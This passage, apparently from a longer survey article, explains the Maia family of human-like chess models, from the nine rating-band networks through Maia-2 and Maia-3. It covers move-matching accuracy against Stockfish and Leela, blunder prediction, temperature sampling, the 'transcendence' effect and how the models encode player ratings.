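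Openings also provide some evidence, because the same full-board position comes up often enough to compare results. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates as almost exactly equal and compared the results of Lichess games with those expected from the players' ratings. Many positions slightly favoured one side, typically by about 2 percentage points of White's score, and the side that did worse also thought for longer. Positions tended to favour the same side in two non-overlapping groups of accounts. This suggests that an equal position can be harder for one side to play, but people choose their openings, so those who enter a line may be unusually good at it.

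## Maia: nine networks trained on nine levels of player

Websites that offer games against a computer usually weaken a strong engine to give ordinary players a chance. They commonly do this by limiting how far ahead the engine searches, and Lichess offers eight such levels. A weakened engine might win as often as a player rated 1300 without making the same mistakes. For example, it could play very well for thirty moves and then lose a rook in a way no person would. Many chess players felt that weakened engines didn't play like people, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg knew of no measurements that settled the question.

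"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" (2020) tested whether an engine weakened to a given level chooses the same moves as people at that level. Weakened engines don't, so the paper introduced Maia, nine networks each trained on the games of one rating band. The results also help show whether weaker players simply play like stronger ones with more random error or have typical errors of their own, a question the endgame study raised.

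### The nine test sets

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into bands 100 rating points wide and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same band. For testing, they drew 10,000 games from each of nine bands, 1100–1199 through 1900–1999. All the games were played in December 2019, a month they kept out of the training data. After some exclusions, each band had about 500,000 positions. In each position, a program had to predict the move the person had played.

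Players of different strengths choose different moves, so a program that gives one answer per position can't be right about everyone. Besides high accuracy, Maia's developers therefore wanted each model to match a particular level of player. A good model of players rated 1500 should be most accurate at that rating, and less accurate the further a player's rating is from it.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped the first 10 half-moves of every game, where a program could score well just by knowing the popular openings. Players probably still make some memorised moves after that, especially in the higher rating bands.

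Maia's data also excludes Bullet and HyperBullet games, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left, when people may move almost at random. The 30-second cutoff removes the final seconds, where Anderson and colleagues found a steep rise in errors, so Maia's results cover mistakes people make when they have at least some time to think.

Games between players of very different strength are missing too. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that without them, a model can't learn how people adapt to a much stronger or weaker opponent. Each band also mixes Blitz, Rapid and Classical games. Lichess rates these separately, so the players in a band are not all equally strong.

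### Weakened engines still match strong players best

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15. These versions matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version, even the shallowest, matched the moves of stronger players more often. At depth 15, accuracy rose from about 36% in the 1100 rating band to 41% in the 1900 band.

Stockfish's deepest searches gave the best predictions for almost every level of player. The version that best predicts a player rated 1100 is therefore far stronger than that player. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with depth, however. In the 1900 band, it was 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15. Depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost equally accurate, although they differ a good deal in playing strength. The differences between strong and weak versions of Stockfish seem to have little to do with the differences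 between strong and weak human players. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the team's own account, compares the weakened versions to regular Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

Leela can be weakened in a different way, by using a copy of its network saved early in training. Like DeepMind's AlphaZero, Leela starts with random moves and improves by playing against itself, so earlier copies are weaker than later ones. Some commentators thought such programs played more like people than Stockfish did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight saved versions, labelled with Leela's internal ratings, which are not comparable to Lichess ratings.

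The strongest version of Leela matched up to 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but each version's accuracy hardly depended on the player's rating. The version labelled 2700 matched 40% of moves by players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike. Weaker versions did slightly better on weak players and the strongest did better on strong players, but none peaked clearly at a particular level, so a half-trained Leela doesn't resemble a human partway through learning chess.

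The flat curves may partly reflect the narrow range of players. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Rapid games and included players rated above 2000. All three of their Leela versions matched these players' moves 7 to 8 percentage points more often than those of players rated up to 1600. Over this wider range, Leela behaves more like Stockfish, whose accuracy also rises with player strength.

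### How Maia works

Maia's networks are the same type as Leela's, but they learn to predict the moves people played. Leela's network is trained on games against itself to predict the moves that its own search favors.

A network of this type receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes Leela's format, which uses twelve grids for the pieces in each position, one for each combination of piece type and colour. The grid for white knights, for example, has a 1 on each square that holds one and a 0 everywhere else. Other grids record castling rights, repetitions and similar facts that can't be determined from the arrangement of the pieces.

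The input also includes the moves just before the current position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe this history as 12 half-moves, Tang and colleagues describe it as the six most recent positions, and Leela's standard format holds the current position and seven earlier ones. In each case, the network receives the last few moves but not the whole game.

The grids then pass through six blocks of two convolutional layers each. A convolutional layer computes new numbers for every square from the numbers on that square and the squares around it. After several layers, the numbers for a square can depend on distant pieces. Maia computes 64 numbers per square in each layer. A much larger network, with 24 blocks and 320 numbers per square, was only slightly more accurate and took far more computation to run.

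At the end, the network scores each of 73 ways of moving from each of the 64 squares, and the program turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. A second output estimates who will win, and training gives the two outputs equal weight.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each network on 12 million games from its own band, using the cross-entropy penalty for the moves. The program used each position with a probability of 1 in 32, to avoid training on many nearly identical positions from the same game. Training ran for 400,000 steps of 1,024 positions, or about 410 million positions per network, counting repeats. The networks don't receive the players' ratings. The nine Maias have the same design and differ only in the games they learned from.

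To make a prediction, Maia evaluates the position once and picks the most likely move. It doesn't search through possible replies, even though search gives Leela much of its strength.

### Accuracy at each level

Every Maia predicted players' moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela in all nine bands. Among the Maias, the network trained on the 1900 band had both the lowest accuracy, 46% for players from the 1100 band, and the highest, 52.9% for players from its own band. The table lists the bands where some of the programs did best.

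| Program | Band with the highest accuracy | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia does best near the rating band it was trained on, and its accuracy falls off on both sides. The peak is usually one band above that, probably because stronger players are generally easier to predict, which shifts every peak upwards. Siu and Istead found that their own model's accuracy tended to rise with both players' ratings.

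Other researchers got similar results with the same networks. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the 1100, 1500 and 1900 Maias matched 51.1%, 52.4% and 53.2% of moves by players in their own rating bands. On the full Maia test set, Siu and Istead compared the Maia nearest to each player's rating with a modern Leela network, both without search. Maia matched 51.2% of moves and Leela matched 43.1%. The Leela network has about 210 million adjustable numbers, against roughly 10 million in each Maia, so Maia's advantage can't come from a larger network. It probably comes from training on human games.

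Most of Maia's advantage over Stockfish in predicting human moves comes from training on human games, and a smaller part comes from matching the model to the players' level. Stockfish at depth 15 matched about 36% of the moves made by players in the 1100 band. Maia 1900, which was trained on stronger players, matched 46%, and Maia 1100 matched just over 50%.

#### Recent moves and search

Including the recent moves raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, even though the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. This may be because people follow plans, and someone who has just brought a knight towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack. Recent moves may also reflect the player's strength, such as whether they are near the top or bottom of the rating band. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

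When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added 10 rounds of Leela's search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. More rounds made no further difference. Search favours moves that still work against good replies, so it probably makes Maia less likely to predict the tempting mistakes that people make.

Jacob and colleagues later used a search tuned to stay close to Maia's original probabilities, and it raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100 and by 1.1 points for players rated 1900. The original loss of accuracy therefore seems to come at least partly from how the search was set up, so it doesn't show that people fail to look ahead.

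### How similar the nine networks are

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often two programs predict the same move. Maia 1100, which models the weakest players, matches Maia 1300 in 79% of positions, Maia 1500 in 74%, Maia 1700 in 69% and Maia 1900, which models the strongest, in 65%. Many of the shared predictions are probably moves that almost anyone would play, such as recapturing a piece.

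This helps explain why choosing the right level adds only 4 or 5 percentage points of accuracy in the 1100 band. Two models can differ in accuracy only where they predict different moves, and Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 do so in about 35% of positions. A difference of 4.5 points over all positions is therefore about 13 points within that 35%. This figure is rough because the agreement rate comes from all nine bands together, but it suggests that a player's level matters a good deal in a minority of positions.

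Not all of the disagreement between the networks reflects skill. Agreement with Maia 1100 falls by 4 or 5 percentage points for every 200 points of rating difference. Extending that trend back to a difference of zero gives about 84% agreement, so two networks trained on different games from the same rating band might still disagree in about one position in six. That would account for nearly half of the disagreement between Maia 1100 and Maia 1900. Training two such networks would be a simple way to check.

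McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that the Maias form a distinct group, because any two of them choose the same move more often than any Maia and an engine do. The margin is small, since the lowest agreement between two Maias is 65%, and Maia 1900 agrees with the strongest Leela in 63% of positions. Engine versions close in strength also agree often, with Stockfish at depths 9 and 11 choosing the same move 74% of the time. The difference between Maia and the engines is clearer when the versions compared are further apart in strength. Stockfish at depth 1 and depth 15 choose the same move in only 45% of positions, and the weakest and strongest Leela versions in the comparison do so in 28%. Weakening an engine therefore changes its moves far more than going from a player rated 1900 to one rated 1100 changes the moves Maia predicts.

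### Are the mistakes typical of a level?

Maia Chess interprets the results as evidence for an "1100-rated style". It argues that if weaker players only mixed good moves with random blunders, no model could capture how they play, because nobody can predict random blunders.

The fact that different Maias do best at different levels is better evidence for this than an accuracy above 50%, which a model could reach by predicting the good moves and missing all the blunders. If weak players chose the same moves as strong ones apart from random blunders, the best prediction would be the same at every level, and the nine networks would give nearly the same answers. But Maia 1100 is clearly better than Maia 1900 at predicting weak players' moves, so in some positions the most common move among weaker players must differ from the most common move among stronger ones. Regan and Haworth's formula can't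 reproduce this difference, because it makes the engine's best move the most likely at every rating.

But a different move isn't always a mistake. Players at different levels may prefer different openings, or choose differently between two equally good moves. To learn about mistakes, we need to know how well Maia predicts people's bad moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish at depth 15 to measure how much each human move lowered the player's win probability. All the programs predicted good moves better than bad ones. According to Microsoft Research, Maia's accuracy exceeds 60% for the best moves. For the most serious blunders, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for free, Maia predicts the exact move about 25% of the time. Guessing a legal move at random would be right about 5% of the time, based on Monroe and colleagues' conservative estimate of 20 legal moves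 on average.

Maia also predicted human moves better than Leela at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then grouped positions by how much better the best move was than the second best. All the programs were more accurate when one move stood out, but Maia's lead over Leela stayed about the same, so its advantage doesn't come only from obvious moves.

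One of Maia Chess's examples shows a mistake that seems specific to players of a certain level. White has a large advantage and can push a pawn to b6, where it attacks Black's queen. The push is tempting but wrong, because the queen can then capture on c5 and White loses most of the advantage. White should capture on a6 with the pawn, which opens lines for an attack on that side of the board. The four Maias from 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which the person in the game played, and the five from 1500 to 1900 predict the capture on a6.

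The team chose this single position to illustrate the point, and the predictions don't show how often players at each level would really make the push. Still, together with the results on serious blunders, the example is good evidence that many mistakes are regular enough to predict from the position and the player's level. The 25% figure covers only positions in which the person did blunder, so it doesn't show how often Maia predicts a blunder that the person avoids. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether a blunder will happen.

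Predicting moves well also doesn't guarantee the right playing strength, just as a weakened engine can play at the right strength but choose moves unlike a human's. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn users that the Maias play better than the people they learned from, because each network makes something like the average move of its band and so avoids many of the errors that individual players make. Jacob and colleagues agree about the weakest Maias, but found that Maia 1900 seems to play below the level of its band in everything except Bullet. They suspect that strong players plan ahead in ways that a network without search can't reproduce.

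### What a wrong prediction means

The move Maia rates most likely differs from the human move in nearly half of all positions, but some of this mismatch is unavoidable. Tang and colleagues note that even a perfect model would match the human move far less than 100% of the time, because human choices vary so much.

Players at the same level don't always choose the same move, so even a perfect model could not match every move. If everyone at a certain level played the same move in half of all positions, and the most popular move had a 40% share in the other half, a model that predicted these shares exactly would still match only 70% of moves. Nobody knows the highest possible match rate for real games, since most positions occur only once. It must be higher than Maia's result, because on a later test set Monroe and colleagues' newest model matched 57.1% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the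 nearest-rated Maia.

The same variety makes it hard to call a particular mistake random. Maia Chess suggests that players could use Maia to separate their predictable blunders from their random ones, and work on the predictable ones. A blunder that Maia predicts is probably common at that level. But if 40% of players find the right move and 30% fall for the same trap, Maia should predict the right move, and falling for the trap would look like a random mistake even though it is common.

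## Predicting blunders, and why the likeliest move hides them

A coach would like to know when a player is likely to make a mistake. In a second experiment, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, without predicting the move itself. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points.

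### Training a network to expect blunders

Labeling a move as a blunder requires engine evaluations of the position before and after it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore used only games that already had a Stockfish analysis, about 10% of the total by their count. Their training games came from April 2017 to September 2019, and their test games from October 2019. As with Maia, they left out the fastest games and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

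Blunders are much rarer than other moves, so the researchers randomly discarded other moves until about 1.5 remained for every blunder. This left 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves for training. The test set had 9 million of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They tested each type of program with the board alone, and again with the board plus the players' ratings, the share of time each player had left, and the engine's score for the position.

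| Program | Board only | Board, ratings, clock and engine score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. A fully connected network takes the board as a list of numbers, with no built-in information about which squares are adjacent. The residual network uses convolutional layers like Maia's, but it doesn't receive the preceding moves. The forest was trained on only 3 million moves, which may partly explain its low score.

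The board alone raises the residual network's accuracy from 50% to 67.7%, and the additions raise it by another 4 percentage points. This fits the endgame study, where the position mattered far more than ratings or time.

Some of those 4 points probably come from the engine score. A player whose win probability is below 10% can't lose another 10 points, so none of that player's moves can count as a blunder. On the Lichess curve, this applies to anyone at least six pawns behind. Without the score, the network has to infer from the board how far behind the player is. The clock might have helped more if the data had included the final 30 seconds.

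### What 71.7% means when blunders are rare

Half of the moves in the test set are blunders, far more than in real games. Suppose instead that one move in ten is a blunder, and that the network is right on 71.7% of blunders and 71.7% of other moves. The second assumption may be wrong, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report only the overall accuracy.

Out of 1,000 moves, 100 are then blunders and 900 are not. The network flags about 72 of the blunders, but it also flags about 255 of the other moves. Only 22% of the flagged moves are blunders, as are about 4% of the moves it doesn't flag.

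A blunder is therefore about twice as likely after a flag (22%) as it is overall (10%). The flags could help a coach choose positions to discuss, but a player who received them during a game would find that most were false alarms. A program that never predicted a blunder would be right on 90% of moves but useless, so accuracy alone is a poor measure when blunders are rare.

The result changes if the network is better at one kind of move than the other. If it caught 60% of blunders and correctly classified 83.4% of other moves, its accuracy on the balanced test would still be 71.7%, and 29% of its flags would be correct. If it instead caught 83.4% of blunders and correctly classified 60% of other moves, only 19% of its flags would be correct.

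The network outputs a number, so a user can also set a higher threshold for flagging a move. Half of the training examples were blunders, so the output has to be corrected for how often blunders occur in real games. If one real move in ten is a blunder, the correction divides the odds implied by the output by nine. An output of 50% then means a 10% chance of a blunder, and an output of 90% means a 50% chance.

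### Positions that many people get wrong

Some positions come up often enough for researchers to count how many players blunder in them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions that had occurred more than 10 times and trained networks to predict whether more than 10% of the players who faced each one had blundered. They trained the networks on 1.06 million positions and tested them on a balanced set of 119,000.

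The fully connected network was right 69.5% of the time, the residual network 75.3%, and a larger residual network 76.9%. These networks received only the arrangement of the pieces, so the fairest comparison is with the residual network's 67.7% when it predicted individual moves from the board alone.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that the task is easier because grouping decisions reduces noise. Suppose that 30% of players blunder in one position and 5% in another, and that equal numbers of players face each. A program given these exact rates would classify both positions correctly every time. In a balanced test on individual moves, it would do best to predict a blunder in the first position and none in the second, but it would be right only about 72% of the time because it couldn't predict which players would blunder.

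If a network is about 72% accurate on individual moves, much of the remaining error could therefore come from differences between players, or from the same player doing better on one day than another, rather than from the network misjudging the positions.

Grouping doesn't remove all the noise. If 11 people face a position with a true blunder rate of 5%, two or more of them will still blunder about 10% of the time, which puts the position in the wrong class. The positions also differ from those in the individual task. Exact positions recur mostly near the start and end of games, so the middlegame is almost absent, and openings and endgames may be easier to classify.

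### Why move models under-report mistakes

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that specialised networks predicted blunders far better than their move-prediction models did, though they don't give figures. An engine could check whether a move model's predicted move is a blunder, but they don't explain how they turned the models' output into blunder predictions.

One likely reason is that people tend to agree on good moves more than on bad ones. Suppose that 40% of players find the only good move in a position, and the other 60% split among four errors (25%, 15%, 12% and 8%). A perfect move model would reproduce these five shares. Its most likely move would still be the good one, so anyone who looked only at that move would expect no blunder, even though most players make one.

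The model's probabilities still contain the information about errors. A program that chooses moves at random according to these probabilities would blunder 60% of the time, as people do. We can also estimate the risk without playing any moves by having an engine grade every legal move and adding up the probabilities of the blunders, which again gives 60%.

Many programs use a setting called the temperature to play somewhere between these two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature near 0 the program almost always picks the likeliest move. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the good move's probability from 40% to 60%, so the program makes a third fewer errors than the people it imitates.

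The problem remains in recent models. Kumar (2026) reports that Otter, a network that also takes the clock and the last 20 moves into account, systematically underpredicts blunders. Kumar says this happens because the model favours the most common move at each level and because blunders are too rare to have much weight in training.

The first reason seems stronger. Cross-entropy pushes the probabilities of rare moves towards their true frequencies too, so rarity alone doesn't make a blunder's predicted probability too low. A network may still learn rare mistakes less well because it has fewer examples of them. To separate the two effects, one would have to add up the probabilities Otter assigns to blunders and compare the total with how often people blunder. Kumar S doesn't report this comparison.

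When one mistake is more common than the best move, a model should predict the mistake. At its lowest rating setting, Maia-2 predicts a mistake in all of the million or more positions that Jiao and colleagues collected. The most likely move therefore hides mistakes mainly where people go wrong in different ways, and it can reveal the traps that catch most players at a given level.

### Do randomly drawn moves contain as many blunders?

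*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* tests this directly by sampling model moves at a temperature of 1 in positions where the human player was short of time, then grading them with Stockfish. With less than 5% of the starting time left, people blundered in 11.6% of positions. The model given the clock time blundered in 11.4%, and an otherwise similar model without it in 9.5%. The paper doesn't state its threshold for a blunder, but the comparison covers the same positions.

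Sampling moves from a model's probabilities can therefore bring its error rate close to the human rate, even in a situation where people err often, but it doesn't correct for information the model lacks. The model without clock information played better than people when time was short and slightly worse when there was plenty, as we would expect if its probabilities were an average over both situations.

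Matching the overall human blunder rate also doesn't show that the model blunders in the same positions as people. A program that blundered in a random 11.6% of positions would match the human rate but wouldn't help predict when a person will blunder. A stricter check would group positions by the model's predicted blunder risk and compare that prediction with the human blunder rate in each group.

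A move model can predict too many mistakes for the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds a small network to Maia-3, the newest Maia model, to adjust the probabilities of its 16 likeliest moves. The network uses Stockfish's evaluations of those moves when the player is rated 2800 or higher, or 2500 or higher in Rapid games. This raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess. Accuracy hardly changed for players rated 2500 to 2600, but most of their positions had no engine evaluations.

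The engine's evaluations helped most, by 41% on Carlson's measure, in positions where Maia-3's most likely move failed to a tactic and the human avoided it. Part of that gain is built in, because Maia-3's first choice was wrong in all of these positions. But the improvement across all positions suggests that Maia-3 predicts that the best players will fall for tactics that they in fact spot. Carlson tested only 105 people at this level. Before Carlson removed them, accounts that belonged to engines or had broken the site's rules supplied at least three quarters of the moves in the sets for players above 3000.

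### Models that outplay the people they learned from

The Maia bots' ratings suggest how far a program that plays its most likely move can outplay the people it learned from. Maia 1100 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, but its bot is rated 1510 in a Rapid game on one Lichess page and 1459 in Blitz on another. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing against it to facing a committee of players rated 1100.

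The effect doesn't hold at every level. The bot that runs Maia 1900 has a Lichess Blitz rating of 1611, about 300 points below the players it learned from.

These ratings are rough evidence. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the models always play the same move in a given position, so the team gave the bots opening books for variety. The books may make the bots stronger, but an opponent who finds a way to beat a predictable bot may be able to use it again.

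Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can beat everyone it learned from. Suppose that k players contribute equally to the training data. A perfectly trained model gives each move y in a position x the average of their probabilities:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

A program that draws moves from this average plays as well as a randomly chosen member of the group, so it can't do better than the best member. A program that plays the most likely move can do better than the best member, because it takes something like a majority vote.

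For example, suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one and finds the best move in the other two. A move drawn at random from the average of their choices is the best move two thirds of the time, the same rate as each player. But in every position, two of the three players find the best move, so the most likely move is always the best one. If all three blundered in the same position, the most likely move there would be a blunder.

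The researchers tested the idea with three networks trained on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks read the moves as text and were not shown the board. Each played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

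To see where the improvement came from, they also examined positions from 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players:

| Temperature | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 40.0% |

Lowering the temperature adds only about 2 percentage points of win probability on average. Most of the benefit comes from a small share of positions, where it adds more than 5 points. We would expect this pattern if lowering the temperature mainly removes occasional large mistakes.

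Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the third network failed to surpass its data because the games of players up to 1500 are less varied. In common positions, the moves in that data set were more alike than those in the other two, which leaves less for a vote to correct. Alternatively, all three networks may have reached the same limit at around 1500, since it is hard to keep track of a game from text alone. Testing stronger networks could help tell these explanations apart.

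Live games against people suggest that Maia's advantage over weak players is smaller than its bot's rating implies. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested their own model, Allie, and a version of Maia that switches to the network nearest the opponent's rating. Against opponents rated about 1100, Maia performed at 1251, while Allie, which drew its moves at random from its probabilities, performed at 1134. The two are different networks, so the gap may not come entirely from how they choose moves. Against opponents rated about 2500, both performed at just under 2140.

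## Maia-2 and Maia-3: one model for all ratings

Each of the nine Maia networks was trained on a separate set of games, so nothing keeps their predictions consistent from one rating to the next. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which the player can give checkmate in one move. Maia 1100 finds the checkmate, but some of the stronger versions, including Maia 1700, choose another move. This probably reflects differences between the separately trained networks that are unrelated to skill, since players are unlikely to get worse at finding such a checkmate as their ratings rise.

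Maia-2 and Maia-3 each use one network for all players, with the ratings as an input. Researchers can therefore keep the position fixed, change only the rating, and see which moves become more or less likely. This makes it easier to tell at what rating people stop making a particular mistake.

### How Maia-2 uses the ratings

Maia-2 sorts players into 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 or higher. Each category has its own list of 128 numbers, which the network learns during training. The network receives one list for the player to move and one for the opponent, along with the current position.

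Maia-2 first uses convolutional layers like Maia's to turn the position into eight grids of numbers, without using the players' ratings. Attention layers then weight each grid based partly on the ratings, so the same features of the board can count for more or less depending on the players' ratings. When Tang and colleagues attached the ratings to the board data instead, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point.

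Maia-2 also learns from games between players of very different strength, which the original Maia's data left out. Tang and colleagues went through 5.1 billion Lichess games in batches of 20,000 and kept only Rapid games. Because games between unequal players are rare, they limited the more common pairings by keeping at most 20 games per batch for each combination of ratings. The 169 million games they kept include about 228,000 between a player below 1100 and one above 2000.

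On Rapid games from the original Maia test, Maia-2 matched 53.2% of human moves, averaged over three groups of players, while the best single Maia network matched 51.4%. This comparison somewhat overstates Maia-2's advantage, because users of the original Maia are supposed to pick the network closest to the player's rating. With the best of the three tested Maia networks chosen for each group, the original averages 52.4%, 0.8 percentage points behind Maia-2. The bigger change from the original is in how Maia-2's predictions vary with rating.

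### Do the predictions improve steadily?

Tang and colleagues call a model's treatment of a position monotonic if the probability of the best move rises with every step up in rating. They call it transitional if the model's most likely move is a weaker one up to some rating and the best move at every rating above that. They counted both patterns in 100,000 positions with Stockfish evaluations:

| Players' Rapid ratings | Monotonic, Maia | Monotonic, Maia-2 | Transitional, Maia | Transitional, Maia-2 |
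|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 1.6% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 1.4% | 28.5% | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| Over 2000 | 1.1% | 26.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% |

The monotonic share is only 27% partly because the test is strict. A position fails if the probability of the best move dips even slightly at any of the eight steps between 1100 and 1900. If the steps were independent, a model would pass in about 27% of positions if that probability rose at 85% of steps, and in about 1% if it rose at 56% of steps. By this rough estimate, moving up one level in the original Maia raises the probability of the best move only slightly more than half the time.

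The difference in the share of transitional positions is much smaller, and it nearly disappears for players above 2000. A higher share isn't always better, since a position where the model predicts the best move at every rating doesn't count as transitional.

Changing the player's own rating changes Maia-2's most likely move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changes it in at most 6%. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, which were trained separately, predict different moves in about 35% of positions. The test positions differ, but the gap between 22% and 35% is consistent with the earlier estimate that nearly half of the disagreement between those two networks came from training them separately.

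None of these tests compares the predictions with what people at each rating did. Tang and colleagues rely on the common experience that players improve steadily. A single network tends to give similar answers for similar ratings, so its predictions could be smooth even where human behaviour isn't. The endgame study found positions in which stronger players blundered more often, and a model that always predicted better play at higher ratings would get those wrong. Tang and colleagues say they encouraged coherence but didn't enforce it, so as not to hide real differences between levels. Researchers could check Maia-2's curve against the share of players at each rating who found the best move, using positions that come up thousands of times.

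### Mistakes that fade and mistakes that stop

In the checkmate puzzle, the probability Maia-2 gives the correct move rises steadily from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900. The most likely move switches from a wrong move to the checkmate at 1500, so the improvement looks abrupt if we look only at the most likely move.

This matters for examples such as the tempting pawn push to b6. According to Anderson and colleagues, the original Maias predict that people stop playing it at a rating of around 1500. The push might only have gone from slightly more popular than the best move to slightly less popular, so the switch doesn't mean that players suddenly learn something at that rating. A mistake ends abruptly only if its probability falls steeply within one or two rating bands, which the transitional test doesn't check.

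Maia-2 also switches from the blunder to the best move at many different ratings, so it predicts no single level at which players stop falling for traps. Jiao and colleagues tested it on positions from their collection. In all of them, it blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at the highest. It chose the best move in 14% of positions at ratings below 1200, 44% at 1200 to 1399, 62% at 1400 to 1599, 78% at 1600 to 1799 and 89% at 1800 to 1999.

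#### What the network registers when it predicts a mistake

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether Maia-2 still registers a threat when it predicts that a weak player will miss it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal numbers to detect 172 features of a position, such as whether a particular piece is under attack. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player's rating.

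The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer on positions that shared a feature. This raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14% to 83%. The information needed to find the best move was therefore mostly present at low ratings, but the original last layer didn't turn it into the right prediction.

Tang and colleagues had found with their own probes that Stockfish's overall evaluation was easier to recover from Maia-2 at higher rating settings, while simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the queen, were no easier to recover. The two results are compatible if Maia-2 represents the basic facts at every rating but evaluates them differently depending on the rating.

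The same network predicts moves at every rating, so it may compute the threats even for weak players because they help it predict strong players' moves. The finding therefore doesn't show that weak players see the threats and fail to act on them, and Jiao and colleagues limit their claim to the model. The same caution applies to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which links higher ratings to greater use of the later layers in Maia-3 and compares this to evidence that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. A later layer is a later step in the network's calculation, which needn't correspond to looking another move ahead.

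### How Maia-3 reads a position

Maia-3 is a family of three models with 5, 23 and 79 million adjustable numbers, built on Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer design. Chessformer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. In Maia-3, each of the board's 64 squares is a token.

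Each square starts as a list of 352 numbers. Of these, 96 record which piece stood on the square in the current position and the seven before it, using 12 numbers per position. The other 256 describe the two players' ratings.

The squares then exchange information in eight rounds. How much square i takes from square j depends on a score:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + Bᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers computed from the current contents of squares i and j, and their product is large when square j holds something relevant to square i. The new term in the design is Bᵢⱼ, which Monroe and colleagues call geometric attention bias. To compute it, the network condenses the whole position into a short list of numbers and uses that list to blend learned patterns, each of which links some pairs of squares more strongly than others.

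Some of these patterns came to resemble the way pieces move, although nobody programmed that in. In one example, White has a rook on c1. The first term of the score picks out important pieces, and B picks out squares a rook's move away. Together they point the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5, which can't move without exposing a more valuable piece. The patterns also change with the stage of the game. In a Leela network with the same design, one pattern covers the moves of many pieces early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

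Monroe and colleagues tested what this contributes by giving the smallest model fixed patterns that don't depend on the position. Its accuracy fell from 55.4% to about 54.7%.

#### Ratings on a continuous scale

Maia-3 has no rating categories. It learns one list of 128 numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes the two for a player rated k:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

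For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.70, so the mixture is 70% weak and 30% strong; at 1600, γ is 0.68. Neighbouring ratings produce nearly the same input, whereas Maia-2's input changes abruptly between rating categories and is the same for everyone rated 2000 or above. We therefore expect Maia-3's predictions to change smoothly with rating, but the rest of the network can still respond unevenly, and Monroe and colleagues didn't repeat the coherence tests.

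The formula accepts any rating up to 5000, but the training data become sparse well below that. Carlson points out that all games above 2600 together get no more weight in training than a single 100-point band. In one middlegame position, setting both ratings to 3200 cut the probability of Maia-3's top move from 65% to 27%, a drop that Carlson thinks the data can't justify.

#### Seven past positions

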